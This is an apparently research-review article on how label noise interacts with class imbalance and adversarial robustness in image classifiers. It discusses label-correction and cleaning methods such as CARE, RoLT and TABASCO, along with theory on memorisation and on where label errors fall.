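Chen and colleagues' method mixes each observed label with the network's prediction and updates the class counts used for logit adjustment after every batch. At an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% noise, it reached 86.71% accuracy. Without logit adjustment it reached 72.96%, and adjusting by the original noisy counts was much worse than not adjusting, at 44.30%.

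The difference between noisy and true frequencies is too small to explain this drop, since the observed ratio of 72 was close to the true ratio of 100. A feedback loop is more likely. Logit adjustment encourages predictions of small classes, those predictions enter the corrected labels, and fixed counts do not offset the shift. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues observed that their corrected labels became more evenly distributed than the true ones.

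They also found that their method did slightly better at 50% noise than at 20% (86.71% against 86.39%), and suggest that the extra noise reduces the class imbalance. The arithmetic gives this idea little support, because the observed ratio falls only from about 88 to 72 between those noise rates, and relabelling adds no new images of trucks to the dataset.

The *CARE* experiments show that removing wrong labels can also backfire. Li and colleagues adapted CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, to CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 10 and 50% noise. They used logit adjustment with several corrected versions of the labels:

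| Labels used for training | Noise rate | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, smallest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noisy labels | 50% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Correction that ignores class size, first setting | 24% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Correction that ignores class size, second setting | 25% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Correction that is stricter for small classes | 28% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| True labels | 0% | 84.8% | 82.9% |

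Halving the noise rate brought no real benefit in one case and lowered the score by almost three points in another. The best correction method left more wrong labels overall but did more to repair labels in the small classes. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to poorly corrected tail labels, which distort the class frequencies used in the adjustment. The overall noise rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a correction method works on long-tailed data.

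### What changes under attack

The balanced-error formula works because an image's errors under the two possible labels add up to one. If the classifier answers automobile, it is wrong under the label truck and right under the label automobile. According to *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), any loss with this kind of symmetry is immune to the noise described here. Cross-entropy lacks this symmetry because its sum over the two labels grows as the network becomes more confident.

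An attack also breaks the symmetry. If an image lies within the perturbation budget of the classifier's boundary, the attacker can make the classifier give either answer. The classifier can then be made wrong under both labels, so the errors add up to two. The following extension to attacks is an illustration, not a published theorem.

Let $c_+$ be the share of true trucks within the budget of the boundary and $c_-$ the same share for automobiles. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the true robust error rates. An automobile labelled truck counts as an error if the attacker can make the classifier answer automobile, which is possible for a share $1 - r_- + c_-$ of automobiles. The measured robust error on the truck label is therefore

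$$\tilde r_+ = (1-\alpha)\,r_+ + \alpha\,(1 - r_- + c_-)$$

and the automobile label has the matching expression. With $\mathrm{RBER}$ for the average of $r_+$ and $r_-$, the average over the two labels is

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{RBER}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathrm{RBER} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} + \frac{\alpha c_- + \beta c_+}{2}$$

The last term, which is new, penalises any classifier whose boundary passes near images, even if its true robust error is low. In a small class, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the penalty depends mostly on how many majority images lie near the boundary.

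A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary and so pays no penalty. Its balanced robust error is 50% on clean and noisy labels alike. A useful classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered images beats it on the noisy labels only if

$$(1-\beta)\,c_- + (1-\alpha)\,c_+ < 1-\alpha-\beta$$

At 40% noise and a class ratio of 100, this requires fewer than about 0.8% of the automobiles to lie within the budget's distance of the boundary, even if no trucks do. At a ratio of 10, the limit is about 7%, and with equal classes it is 33%.

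For example, suppose a classifier is perfect on unaltered images and 5% of each class lies near its boundary, so its true robust accuracy is 95%. At a class ratio of 100, its balanced robust error measured with the noisy labels is 52.1%, worse than the 50% for giving the same answer every time. With equal classes, its measured error is 43%, so it still scores better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

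Real image classifiers are far from the 0.8% limit. Even on clean, balanced CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' adversarially trained network by 35 points. At least 35% of the test images therefore lay within the attack's perturbation budget of a decision boundary, although that experiment had ten classes rather than two.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, a perfect attacker, equal weight for each observed label and a loss that counts errors. It also assumes that wrong labels depend only on the true class. Real adversarial training uses cross-entropy and a limited number of images, so it may not necessarily produce a classifier that gives every image the same label.

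The order in which the experimenter adds noise and imbalance also matters here. If the experimenter adds noise first and then deletes examples according to their observed labels, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay at 0.4, and the condition becomes $c_- + c_+ < 1/3$ at every imbalance ratio. A useful classifier can then have up to a third of the majority class near its boundary, instead of 0.8%, before a constant answer scores better.

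## Does it matter whether wrong labels fall on common or rare images?

Wrong labels harm robustness more when they fall on common kinds of image than on rare ones. An ordinary photograph of a truck resembles many others, so if a classifier fits a wrong label on it, an attacker can alter any of those similar images to look more like it and get the same wrong label. Fitting a wrong label on an unusual photograph, such as one of a truck half buried in snow, puts few other images at risk because few resemble it. Two datasets with the same noise rate can therefore produce classifiers with very different robustness.

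### A long tail that absorbs the noise

Paleka and Sanyal proved this for a simple distribution in their Proposition 6. The images are points on a number line, grouped into intervals of length 1/2 with gaps of 1/2 between them. Each interval stands for a subgroup of similar images. The $A$ common subgroups split half of all images equally, and the $B$ rare ones split the other half equally. Each common subgroup therefore holds $1/(2A)$ of the images and each rare one holds $1/(2B)$, which is much less because $B$ is much larger than $A$. Every point truly belongs to the same class.

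The proposition compares two kinds of noise with the same average rate $\eta$. Uniform noise flips every label with probability $\eta$. Tail noise flips labels in the rare subgroups with probability $2\eta$ and leaves all labels in the common subgroups correct. The perturbation budget $\rho$ is below 1/2, so an attacker cannot move an image across a gap into another subgroup.

Suppose the number of training images is proportional to $A$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the label noise is uniform, then with high probability every classifier that interpolates the training data has an adversarial risk above some constant. With tail noise, there is an interpolating classifier whose risk is only of order $A/B$.

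For example, take 10 common subgroups, 10,000 rare ones, 200 training images and a noise rate of 10%. Let the budget be just under 1/2, so that one wrong label exposes nearly its whole subgroup to attack. Both kinds of noise then produce 20 wrong labels on average.

Under uniform noise, each training image has a probability of $\eta/(2A) = 0.5\%$ of landing in a given common subgroup with a wrong label. The chance that none of the 200 training images does so is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. The other 63% of common subgroups therefore receive at least one wrong label, and together they hold about 31.7% of all images. The rare subgroups add 0.05 percentage points, so the risk is about a third.

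Under tail noise, the 20 wrong labels almost always fall in 20 different rare subgroups. Each subgroup holds 0.005% of the images, so the risk is 0.1%. In general, $\eta m$ wrong labels among $m$ training images affect at most a fraction $\eta m/(2B)$ of the distribution. With $m = 2A/\eta$, as in this example, this bound equals $A/B$.

The protection depends on the size of the training set. These are the lowest risks that any interpolating classifier can reach in the example as the data grow:

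| Training images | Average per rare subgroup | Uniform noise | Tail noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 1,400 | 0.07 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 52% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 70% | 32% |

Wrong labels on rare images are harmless only while the dataset is too small to cover the rare subgroups. With 100,000 images, most rare subgroups contain a wrong label, and these errors do as much damage as uniform noise did with 200 images.

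Also, Proposition 6 guarantees only that a robust interpolating classifier exists. Trained networks tend to spread an error over a wider region, so their risk under tail noise could be much higher than $A/B$.

### When the rare images form a class of their own

Because the construction has one true class, a classifier can give the same answer almost everywhere and be right about every subgroup it has never seen. In the example, the 200 training images cover only about 100 of the 10,000 rare subgroups, so such a classifier labels the other 9,900 correctly.

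A rare class has no such default. Suppose instead that the common subgroups are automobiles, the rare ones are trucks, and the classifier predicts automobile unless it was trained on a correctly labelled truck from the same subgroup. With clean labels, it recognises about 100 of the 10,000 truck subgroups, or 1%. If 20% of the trucks are labelled automobile, it recognises about 80, which reduces the class's accuracy by a fifth. In the original construction, the same number of wrong labels exposed 0.2% of the tail.

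A real network does better on unseen trucks because it learns features that many trucks share. But the example is consistent with Feldman and Zhang's finding that networks memorise some training images whose labels help them classify similar test images, and that this matters most for under-represented subgroups. If an image in one of these subgroups has the wrong label, the network has few other images to learn the right label from.

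*Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) calls errors of this type tail-to-head noise, because they move images from small classes into large ones. This noise leaves the small class with fewer correctly labelled images and also leads the network to associate that class's features with a large class. Proposition 6 concerns rare subgroups whose true label matches the label of everything around them, so it gives no reason to tolerate labelling errors in rare classes.

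### Random errors compared with chosen ones

According to Paleka and Sanyal's Theorem 5, uniform noise is nearly as harmful as the worst errors a saboteur could choose, even if tail noise is close to harmless.

The theorem compares two ways of corrupting a training set. A poisoner picks $\eta m$ points anywhere in the distribution, gives them wrong labels and adds them to $(1-\eta)m$ random, correctly labelled images. Uniform noise instead flips each label in a random training set of $T$ images with probability $\eta$. For each kind of corruption, let $R$ be the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier that interpolates the result. If the poisoner's risk is at least some constant, and $T$ is at least of order $m \log m$, then

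$$R^{\mathrm{uniform}}_{2\rho} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, R^{\mathrm{poison}}_{\rho}$$

Paleka and Sanyal explain the result by noting that a poisoner's wrong label does much harm only in a dense region, where uniform noise will also put wrong labels. In the proof, the poisoner's wrong labels expose $\eta m$ balls of radius $\rho$. The argument then follows the proof of Theorem 2, the paper's lower bound for uniform noise. It drops the sparsest balls, leaving enough to cover half of the exposed images, and random sampling eventually puts a wrong label in every remaining ball. The logarithm comes from the extra samples needed to hit the last few balls.

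Doubling the attacker's budget makes up for poorly placed wrong labels. In the number-line example, a poisoner can put a wrong label in the middle of each common subgroup, where an attacker with a budget of 1/4 can reach it from anywhere in the subgroup. Ten such labels create a risk of 50%. A random wrong label may fall at one end of the subgroup, and reaching it from the other end takes a budget of 1/2. With a budget just under 1/2, uniform noise in 200 images gives a risk of 32%, which is more than half the risk the poisoner creates.

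"Nearly as harmful" is therefore a loose comparison. For a training set of 50,000 images, the logarithm is about 11, so uniform noise may need roughly eleven times as many images and wrong labels to reach half the poisoner's risk at twice the budget. The condition on the poisoner's risk is also hard to meet with photographs, because few new images lie within the usual budgets of any training image. Theorems 2 and 5 share this limitation.

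### Human errors under attack

Proposition 6 is relevant to real datasets only if people's mistakes fall mostly on unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal tested whether they do, using Wei and colleagues' human labels, CIFAR-10N (about 9% wrong) and CIFAR-100N (about 40% wrong).

For each dataset, they trained one ResNet34 until it fitted all the human labels, another on the original labels, and a third on labels with uniform noise at the human error rate. They then attacked the networks using PGD in the $L_\infty$ norm, with perturbation limits from 0.001 to 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The largest limit is about a third of the usual 8/255.

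On both datasets, uniform noise led to higher adversarial error than human noise. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, although about 4,500 of the 50,000 human labels were wrong. Paleka and Sanyal plot the adversarial errors as curves and give no table, so the order of the three networks is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

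Paleka and Sanyal explain the result with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. In CIFAR-10, the images that people mislabelled had a higher average score than the dataset as a whole. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that human errors concentrate in the long tail of atypical images. This inference holds only if the scores were calculated with the original labels. A wrong label would raise the score of even a typical image, because networks trained without that image would rarely predict the wrong label.

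The two kinds of noise also differ in which classes they confuse. People mostly confuse similar classes, such as truck and automobile, while uniform noise also labels trucks as frogs. Human errors might do less harm because the wrong class is similar to the right one, rather than because the image is unusual. One could separate these explanations by preserving how often people confuse each pair of classes but assigning the errors to random images within each class. If the network then became much less robust, the choice of images would be responsible.

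### The same errors on easy and hard images

A more recent experiment varies only which images get the wrong labels. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They gave random labels to either the 5,000 easiest or the 5,000 hardest images, then trained adversarially on the whole set. One random label in ten is right by chance, so the noise rate is about 9% in both cases, close to that of CIFAR-10N.

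Robust accuracy fell steadily during training when the easy images had wrong labels, but stayed close to that of a network trained on the original labels when the hard images did. Clean accuracy fell in both cases. The wrong labels were random in both, so their similarity to the true classes cannot explain the difference in robustness.

Networks had little robustness to lose on the hard images. When Lee and colleagues left the 5,000 hardest images out of adversarial training, the network got almost none of them right under attack, but it could fit all of them when they were included. A network that had not trained on the 5,000 easiest images was still fairly accurate on them. The network thus had to memorise the labels of hard images one by one, but could infer those of easy images from the rest of the data.

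Removing larger groups gave a similar result. Adversarial training reached 51.80% robust accuracy with all 50,000 images, 49.71% without the 10,000 easiest, and 53.36% without the 10,000 hardest. But removing the hardest images also lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, so correct labels on hard images helped the network classify unaltered images but not attacked ones.

Lee and colleagues explain this by assuming that hard images lack features that survive an attack, so the network has to rely on fragile features and details specific to each image. They tested this by training on 10,000 images at a time. Ordinary training reached similar clean accuracy with the hardest images (77.60%) and the easiest (78.46%). Adversarial training reached 39.56% robust accuracy with the easiest images but only 8.68% with the hardest, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

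The CIFAR-10 result agrees with Proposition 6 about where wrong labels do most harm, but the reasons may differ. In the proposition, wrong labels on rare images do little harm because few other images lie near each mislabeled one. In the experiment, even correct labels on hard images contributed little to average robustness. Hard images are also not always rare. A cat that looks like a dog may be hard because many similar images lie near the boundary between the two classes.

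### What the noise rate leaves out

The noise rate gives the number of wrong labels but not how many other images lie near them. Information about how much the errors depend on the image does not settle this either. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, measure that dependence as

$$\mathrm{nth} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| p_i - \bar p_{y_i} \big\|_2^2$$

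where $p_i$ lists the probabilities of the labels that image $i$ might receive, and $\bar p_{y_i}$ is the average of these lists over all images of the same true class. The measure is zero if every image in a class has the same chance of each label.

In the number-line example, tail noise gives half the images a 20% chance of a wrong label and the other half no chance. Moving all the noise to the common subgroups would leave the noise rate and this measure unchanged. But with 200 training images, the lowest possible adversarial risk would rise from 0.1% to about 43%.

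Islam and colleagues created image-dependent label noise by degrading images, for example with blur or fog, and having four classifiers label them. They then trained networks on the original images with these labels. At a noise rate of 19.4%, ordinary training reached 78.9% clean accuracy with labels from snow-covered images and 79.1% with labels that weaker classifiers had given to undamaged images. The source of the errors mattered more at higher noise rates, and two standard methods for noisy labels failed in ways that did not appear on the older benchmark at comparable rates. Islam and colleagues did not test the networks under attack.

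Research on both label noise and adversarial attacks often assumes that label errors are uniform. *rSDNet* (2026), for example, presents a training method meant to withstand both, but its theorem on label noise relies on this assumption. Such a guarantee may be too pessimistic about human errors on atypical images, and it does not show whether a particular rare class is safe.

A more useful audit would report separate noise rates for typical and atypical images within each class. If 80% of a dataset's images are typical, an overall noise rate of 9% could mean 9% in both groups, or 2% among typical images and 37% among atypical ones. The experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the second dataset would give better average robustness, but it would have far fewer correct labels for atypical images. If those images make up most of a small class, that class could lose much of its accuracy while the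 average hardly changes.

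## Can training tell a rare image from a mislabelled one?

Training can only partly distinguish rare images from mislabelled ones. A network finds it hard to fit both a mislabelled truck and a correctly labelled but unusual truck, because each differs from the other images with its label. Most errors stand out in a class with many correct labels, but not in a small class with many wrong ones. In that case, the usual ways of cleaning data discard correct labels that the class needs.

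### Why low loss is a poor guide in small classes

The most common cleaning method is the small-loss rule, which treats training images with low loss as correctly labelled. A network learns patterns shared by many images before it memorises individual labels, so the rule relies on losses from early in training, when correct labels tend to have low loss and wrong ones high loss. Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks, each on low-loss images selected by the other. DivideMix (2020) fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the images' losses and treats the high-loss group as unlabelled.

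*Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, by Wei and colleagues, explains why a high loss does not reliably indicate a wrong label in long-tailed data. Networks learn the head classes first, and for much of training they classify tail images as head classes. A correct label from a tail class, such as "truck", then has a high loss, just as a wrong one does. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% noise, the losses did not separate correctly labelled tail images from mislabelled ones.

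Suppose that early in training a network gives the label "airplane" a probability of 0.80 for a typical airplane, which is a loss of 0.22. It gives the label "truck" a probability of 0.05 both for a real truck and for an automobile labelled truck, so both have a loss of 3.0. Any loss threshold that keeps the real truck also keeps the automobile, and a threshold set for the whole dataset discards both. The network then trains on fewer trucks and becomes even less likely to predict "truck", so the threshold discards more real trucks.

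### Distance from the class average

Wei and colleagues' method, RoLT, replaces loss with distance. It uses the network's features, the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before its last layer. Even when some labels are wrong, images of one class tend to have similar features. The method works through each observed label separately:

1. Average the features of all images with that label. The result is the label's prototype.
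2. Measure the squared distance from each image's features to the prototype.
3. Fit a mixture of two Gaussian curves to these distances, one for images near the prototype and one for those farther away.
4. Accept an image's label if its distance is more likely under the nearer curve.
5. Recompute the prototype from the accepted images only, and divide the images again.

Working label by label matters because a distance that is ordinary in a varied class may be extreme in a uniform one. RoLT keeps the rejected images but gives each a soft label, which is an equally weighted average of the original label, the network's prediction, the class with the nearest prototype and a uniform distribution over all classes.

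Wei and colleagues tested the distance measure by calculating its AUC on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly labelled image lies closer to the prototype than a randomly chosen mislabelled image with the same label. Guessing would score 50%.

| Noise rate | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
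|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 82.8% | 90.6% |
| 50% | 92.0% | 87.4% | 73.6% | 85.2% |

An AUC of 73.6% is of limited use when most labels are wrong, although Wei and colleagues consider these scores high even for tail classes. Suppose a label has 10 correct images and 50 wrong ones, and the distances for the two groups follow Gaussian curves of equal width. At this AUC, a threshold that keeps 8 of the correct images also keeps about 24 of the wrong ones, so the share of correct images rises only from 17% to 25%.

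The AUC scores cover distance alone, so they do not show that distance works better than loss. Better evidence comes from RoLT+, which replaces DivideMix's loss-based selection with the distance-based one. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the two methods finished training with nearly equal accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 10 (74.5% for DivideMix and 74.7% for RoLT+). At a ratio of 100, DivideMix finished at 32.7% and RoLT+ at 54.1%. Much of that gap opened late in training, since their best accuracies during training were 59.6% and 65.6%.

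The smallest classes gained little in absolute terms. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% noise, RoLT's softened labels raised accuracy in classes with fewer than 20 images from 0.04% to 1.74%. Giving small classes more weight late in training brought their accuracy to 6.22%.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that RoLT also has a weakness. Its mixture always has two parts, so it rejects some images even when every label is correct. The rejected images are those farthest from the class average, where atypical images tend to lie.

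### When most images under a label are wrong

A prototype is unreliable when many of the images it averages are mislabelled. If only 5% of the images labelled truck show trucks, their average mostly reflects airplanes and automobiles, and a real truck may lie farther from it than an airplane does. Lu and colleagues found that even in a tail class where 53% of the labels were correct, the distances of correctly and wrongly labelled images from a plain class average overlapped heavily. Their method, TABASCO, measures each image in two ways and chooses which measure to use for each label.

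One measure starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which some cleaning methods use instead of loss to compare the network's probabilities with the observed label. If the network gives the observed label a probability $p$, the divergence works out to

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p\log p - (1+p)\log(1+p)\big]$$

The divergence and cross-entropy both depend only on $p$, the probability the model assigns to an image's given label. Lu and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between two images' divergences that shrinks to zero as their values of $p$ approach each other. In a tail class, $p$ is low for both correct and wrong labels, so neither measure can separate them.

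The rest of the network's output may still help. TABASCO multiplies the divergence by a weight, which is the highest probability given to any class divided by $p$. Two images labelled truck might both have $p = 0.05$ and a divergence of 0.59. One is a real truck, but the network's top guess is automobile at 0.30. The other is an airplane, which the network identifies correctly with a probability of 0.90. The weights are 6 and 18, which give scores of about 3.6 and 10.7 before the method caps large weights. The airplane scores higher because the network gives its top guess a higher probability.

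The other measure is the similarity of an image's features to an adaptive centroid. For each observed label, TABASCO finds the class that the network predicts most strongly on average, then averages the features of the images with that label that the network most confidently assigns to that class. This centroid is purer than a plain average, but it may represent the wrong class, such as airplanes under the label "truck". To detect this, TABASCO compares centroids. If the "truck" centroid nearly matches the "airplane" centroid and is averaged from fewer confident images, TABASCO accepts the "truck" images far from it instead of those close to it.

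The weighted divergence works best under symmetric noise, where the mislabelled images come from many classes and the network tends to predict each one's true class. Such a mix of images produces a poor centroid. Under asymmetric noise, the mislabelled images all come from one similar class, and the network easily learns to give both classes the same label. Its probabilities then look alike for correct and wrong labels, but the features still differ enough for the centroid to help.

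Lu and colleagues report these accuracies at an imbalance ratio of about 10 and nominal noise rates of 40%:

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | DivideMix | RoLT | TABASCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 34.5% | 54.7% | 43.0% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 32.1% | 42.0% | 39.3% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 62.9% | 69.4% | 58.3% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 38.1% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 53.8% |
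| Mini-ImageNet, web errors | 31.5% | 49.0% | 24.2% | 49.7% |

TABASCO's lead over DivideMix is large under asymmetric noise but less than two points for symmetric noise and web errors. RoLT did worse than ordinary training in two of the five settings. Part of the gap between RoLT and TABASCO may arise because, after selection, TABASCO keeps learning from the rejected images as unlabelled data, while the basic version of RoLT does not.

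### Evidence from outside the training set

RoLT and TABASCO assess each label using a network trained on the same faulty data. CARE, published by Li and colleagues in 2026, also uses CLIP, a model that was not trained on those labels. Because CLIP was pretrained on images and captions, it can compare a photograph with the word "truck" without any training on the dataset.

CARE combines three sources of evidence about each image's label: the observed label, CLIP's match between the image and the class names, and the prediction of a CLIP image network adapted to the dataset. From the last two, it takes the confidence scores for the top few classes. It includes more classes for head classes and fewer for tail classes, so a tail label needs stronger agreement. CARE adds up this evidence across epochs, relabels the image with the best-supported class, and recounts the images in each class for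 logit adjustment.

On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 50% noise, this cut the share of wrong labels in the smallest classes from 72.8% to 53.3%. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.3% in those classes and fell from 83.4% to 81.8% in the largest ones. More than half of the labels in the smallest classes were still wrong, so CLIP's pretraining must account for much of the accuracy there.

Results at an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% noise support that reading. Li and colleagues compare CARE with other recent methods, including RCAL (2023) and ECBS (2024), which both try to limit the damage from wrong labels by improving the network's features:

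| Method on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.2% |
| RoLT, with extra weight on small classes | 21.1% |
| RCAL | 30.3% |
| ECBS | 39.1% |
| CLIP, no training on the dataset | 64.4% |
| CLIP with Chen and colleagues' label correction | 66.7% |
| CLIP with logit adjustment | 75.3% |
| CLIP with logit adjustment and CARE | 76.7% |

Even before training on any of the dataset's images, CLIP beats every method that doesn't use it. CARE adds 1.4 points. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with a ResNet and a set of word vectors, CARE raised accuracy from 45.4% to 47.0%. On a 50-class part of WebVision, which has real label errors from the web, adding CARE to CLIP with logit adjustment raised accuracy from 85.1% to 85.3%, but slightly lowered it on ImageNet's test images, from 84.3% to 83.8%.

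### Why one image is not enough evidence

Feldman explained why a method confined to the training set can't fully distinguish rare images from mislabelled ones. He treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so in any dataset some appear exactly once.

Such a lone image may come from a subgroup that makes up about one in $n$ of all images, where $n$ is the size of the training set. Memorising its label then helps with every future image from that subgroup. The image may instead be an outlier that will never recur, in which case memorising its label doesn't help. The learner can't tell from a single image which case applies, so it has to memorise the useless labels to get the useful ones.

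Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing. If a learner leaves some of these lone images unfitted, its expected error satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{number of lone images not fitted}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a subgroup's share of all images, and $\tau_1$ is the average $\alpha$ of subgroups that appear exactly once among $n$ images.

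Feldman works this out for 50,000 images and 50,000 subgroups whose sizes follow Zipf's law, in which the $i$-th largest subgroup has a share proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the images are the only one from their subgroup, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. The rarest subgroup has a share of only $0.09/n$, so fitting the average lone image reduces error about five times as much as fitting one from that subgroup. With ten balanced classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the lone images adds about 7 percentage points.

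Wrong labels weaken the case for memorising but do not remove it. When labels may be wrong, the extra error from leaving a lone image unfitted is multiplied by $\kappa$, the margin by which the observed label is more likely to be right than any other. If a mislabelled image has many close relatives in the dataset, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the recorded one is unnecessary or harmful.

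This condition matters in small classes. At 40% symmetric noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, an image labelled truck is more likely to be an airplane than a truck. Unless the image itself suggests a truck, the observed label is no longer the best guess, and Feldman's reason for memorising it no longer applies. The argument is strongest for rare subgroups in a dataset with few labelling errors, and weakest for small classes in which mislabelled images from large classes outnumber the correct ones.

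Feldman and Zhang looked for the effect in real images. When they removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed a random 32%. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled. They also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, whose classification depended strongly on at least one memorised training image of the same class. Of these, 1,298 depended strongly on only one. In most pairs, the training and test images looked alike.

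Limiting memorisation therefore reduces accuracy. Feldman gives the example of differentially private training, which restricts how much any one training image can affect the network. In a 2017 experiment on photographs of house numbers, a network trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same network without the restriction. Feldman's theory also accounts for findings that accuracy drops most for less common groups.

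In their 2025 survey of memorisation, Li and colleagues argue that small classes, atypical images and errors each need their own remedy. A lobster half hidden by clutter calls for better features or more varied training images, while a crab labelled as a lobster calls for a new label. Treating the lobster as an error discards a valid example, and duplicating the crab adds more wrong labels. The survey's point is sound, but it does not solve Feldman's problem. If the dataset has only one such lobster, telling it from an error requires outside evidence, such as a pretrained model or a person who checks the picture.

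### The same confusion in adversarial training

RoLT, TABASCO and CARE are all designed to improve accuracy on unaltered images, and the results above measure only that. The methods may rank differently under attack, because training on an atypical image can raise this accuracy while leaving robustness unchanged or even reducing it.

Adversarial training has no better way to tell the two kinds of image apart, and tends to leave both unfitted. To see how this affects test images, Sanyal and colleagues matched them with unfitted atypical training images, using Feldman and Zhang's estimates of how much each training image affects the prediction for each test image. In pairs from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the two images looked nearly the same and unlike the rest of their class. An adversarially trained network misclassified both images, while an ordinary network got them right. The team picked these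 pairs by eye, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is. More systematic evidence is that the unfitted CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores than other images of their class.

Sanyal and colleagues illustrated this trade-off with an artificial example. They scattered circles of different sizes over a plane, gave each circle one of two classes, and drew training points evenly from the circles. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but often left the boundary very close to the circles' edges. Adversarial training ignored the smallest circles but kept the boundary well away from the large ones.

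With enough capacity and time, adversarial training fits atypical images, but this adds little robustness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They counted an image as atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15, as it was for about 40% of the training set. By the end, the networks classified nearly all of these images correctly, and most of them even under attack. On similar test images, clean accuracy rose to almost 40% during training, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10%.

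Xu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. A network needs many more examples to become robust than to become accurate on unaltered images, and a rare subgroup supplies only one or a few. Memorising one odd-looking truck can teach a network to recognise a similar truck, but not every slightly altered version of it.

In adversarial training, atypical images also reduced accuracy on typical ones. A ResNet18 trained adversarially on typical images alone reached 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. Adding all the atypical images lowered these figures to 85% and 44%, although the training set had grown and CIFAR-100 has few wrong labels. Xu and colleagues saw no such harm in ordinary training. They suspect the harm comes from atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to classify everything with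 those features as a plate will misclassify apples.

A correct label can affect robustness much as a wrong one does. For example, training on a round red plate labelled "plate" shifts the network in the same direction as training on an apple labelled "plate".

### Giving hard images less influence

If the two kinds of image are hard to tell apart, a training method can instead limit the harm from both. Stopping early is the simplest way, but it gives up atypical images altogether. Xu and colleagues' alternative, Benign Adversarial Training, tries to keep the harmless ones. It gives each attacked training image a score $q$, the highest probability that the network assigns to a wrong class. If the image has a high memorisation score and the network currently gets it wrong, its loss counts with a weight of

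$$w = e^{-\alpha q}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. All other images keep a weight of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, an odd plate that the network calls an apple with a probability of 0.9 counts for 0.41 of a normal image. With $\alpha = 2$ it counts for 0.17. A second term in the loss pulls together the features of typical images from the same class and pushes different classes apart.

The following CIFAR-100 results, for a ResNet18 under a PGD attack, compare the method with standard adversarial training at its most robust and at its most accurate point:

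| | Typical, clean | Typical, robust | Atypical, clean | Atypical, robust | All, clean | All, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, most robust point | 90.6% | 59.0% | 29.5% | 7.7% | 56.9% | 27.4% |
| Standard, most accurate point | 88.3% | 51.0% | 40.1% | 8.3% | 57.8% | 21.9% |
| Benign Adversarial Training, $\alpha = 1$ | 92.3% | 58.8% | 36.3% | 8.7% | 59.5% | 27.3% |

Between the two stopping points, standard training gains 10.6 points of clean accuracy on atypical images and loses 8 points of robust accuracy on typical ones. Benign Adversarial Training achieves most of the gain in clean accuracy without the loss in robust accuracy. But it leaves atypical images as easy to attack as before, and its overall robustness is no better than that of standard training stopped at the right time.

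The method also needs memorisation scores, which take a lot of computation to estimate, and its score $q$ does not identify wrong labels. An apple mislabelled as a plate would get the same low weight as the unusual plate. The low weight helps when the label is wrong, but if the plate belongs to a small class, it takes away one of that class's few correct examples.

Lee and colleagues found more evidence that memorising hard images damages robustness. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of their adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fall on test images. Robust accuracy on the easiest training images did not change at that point, so those images are unlikely to have caused the fall.

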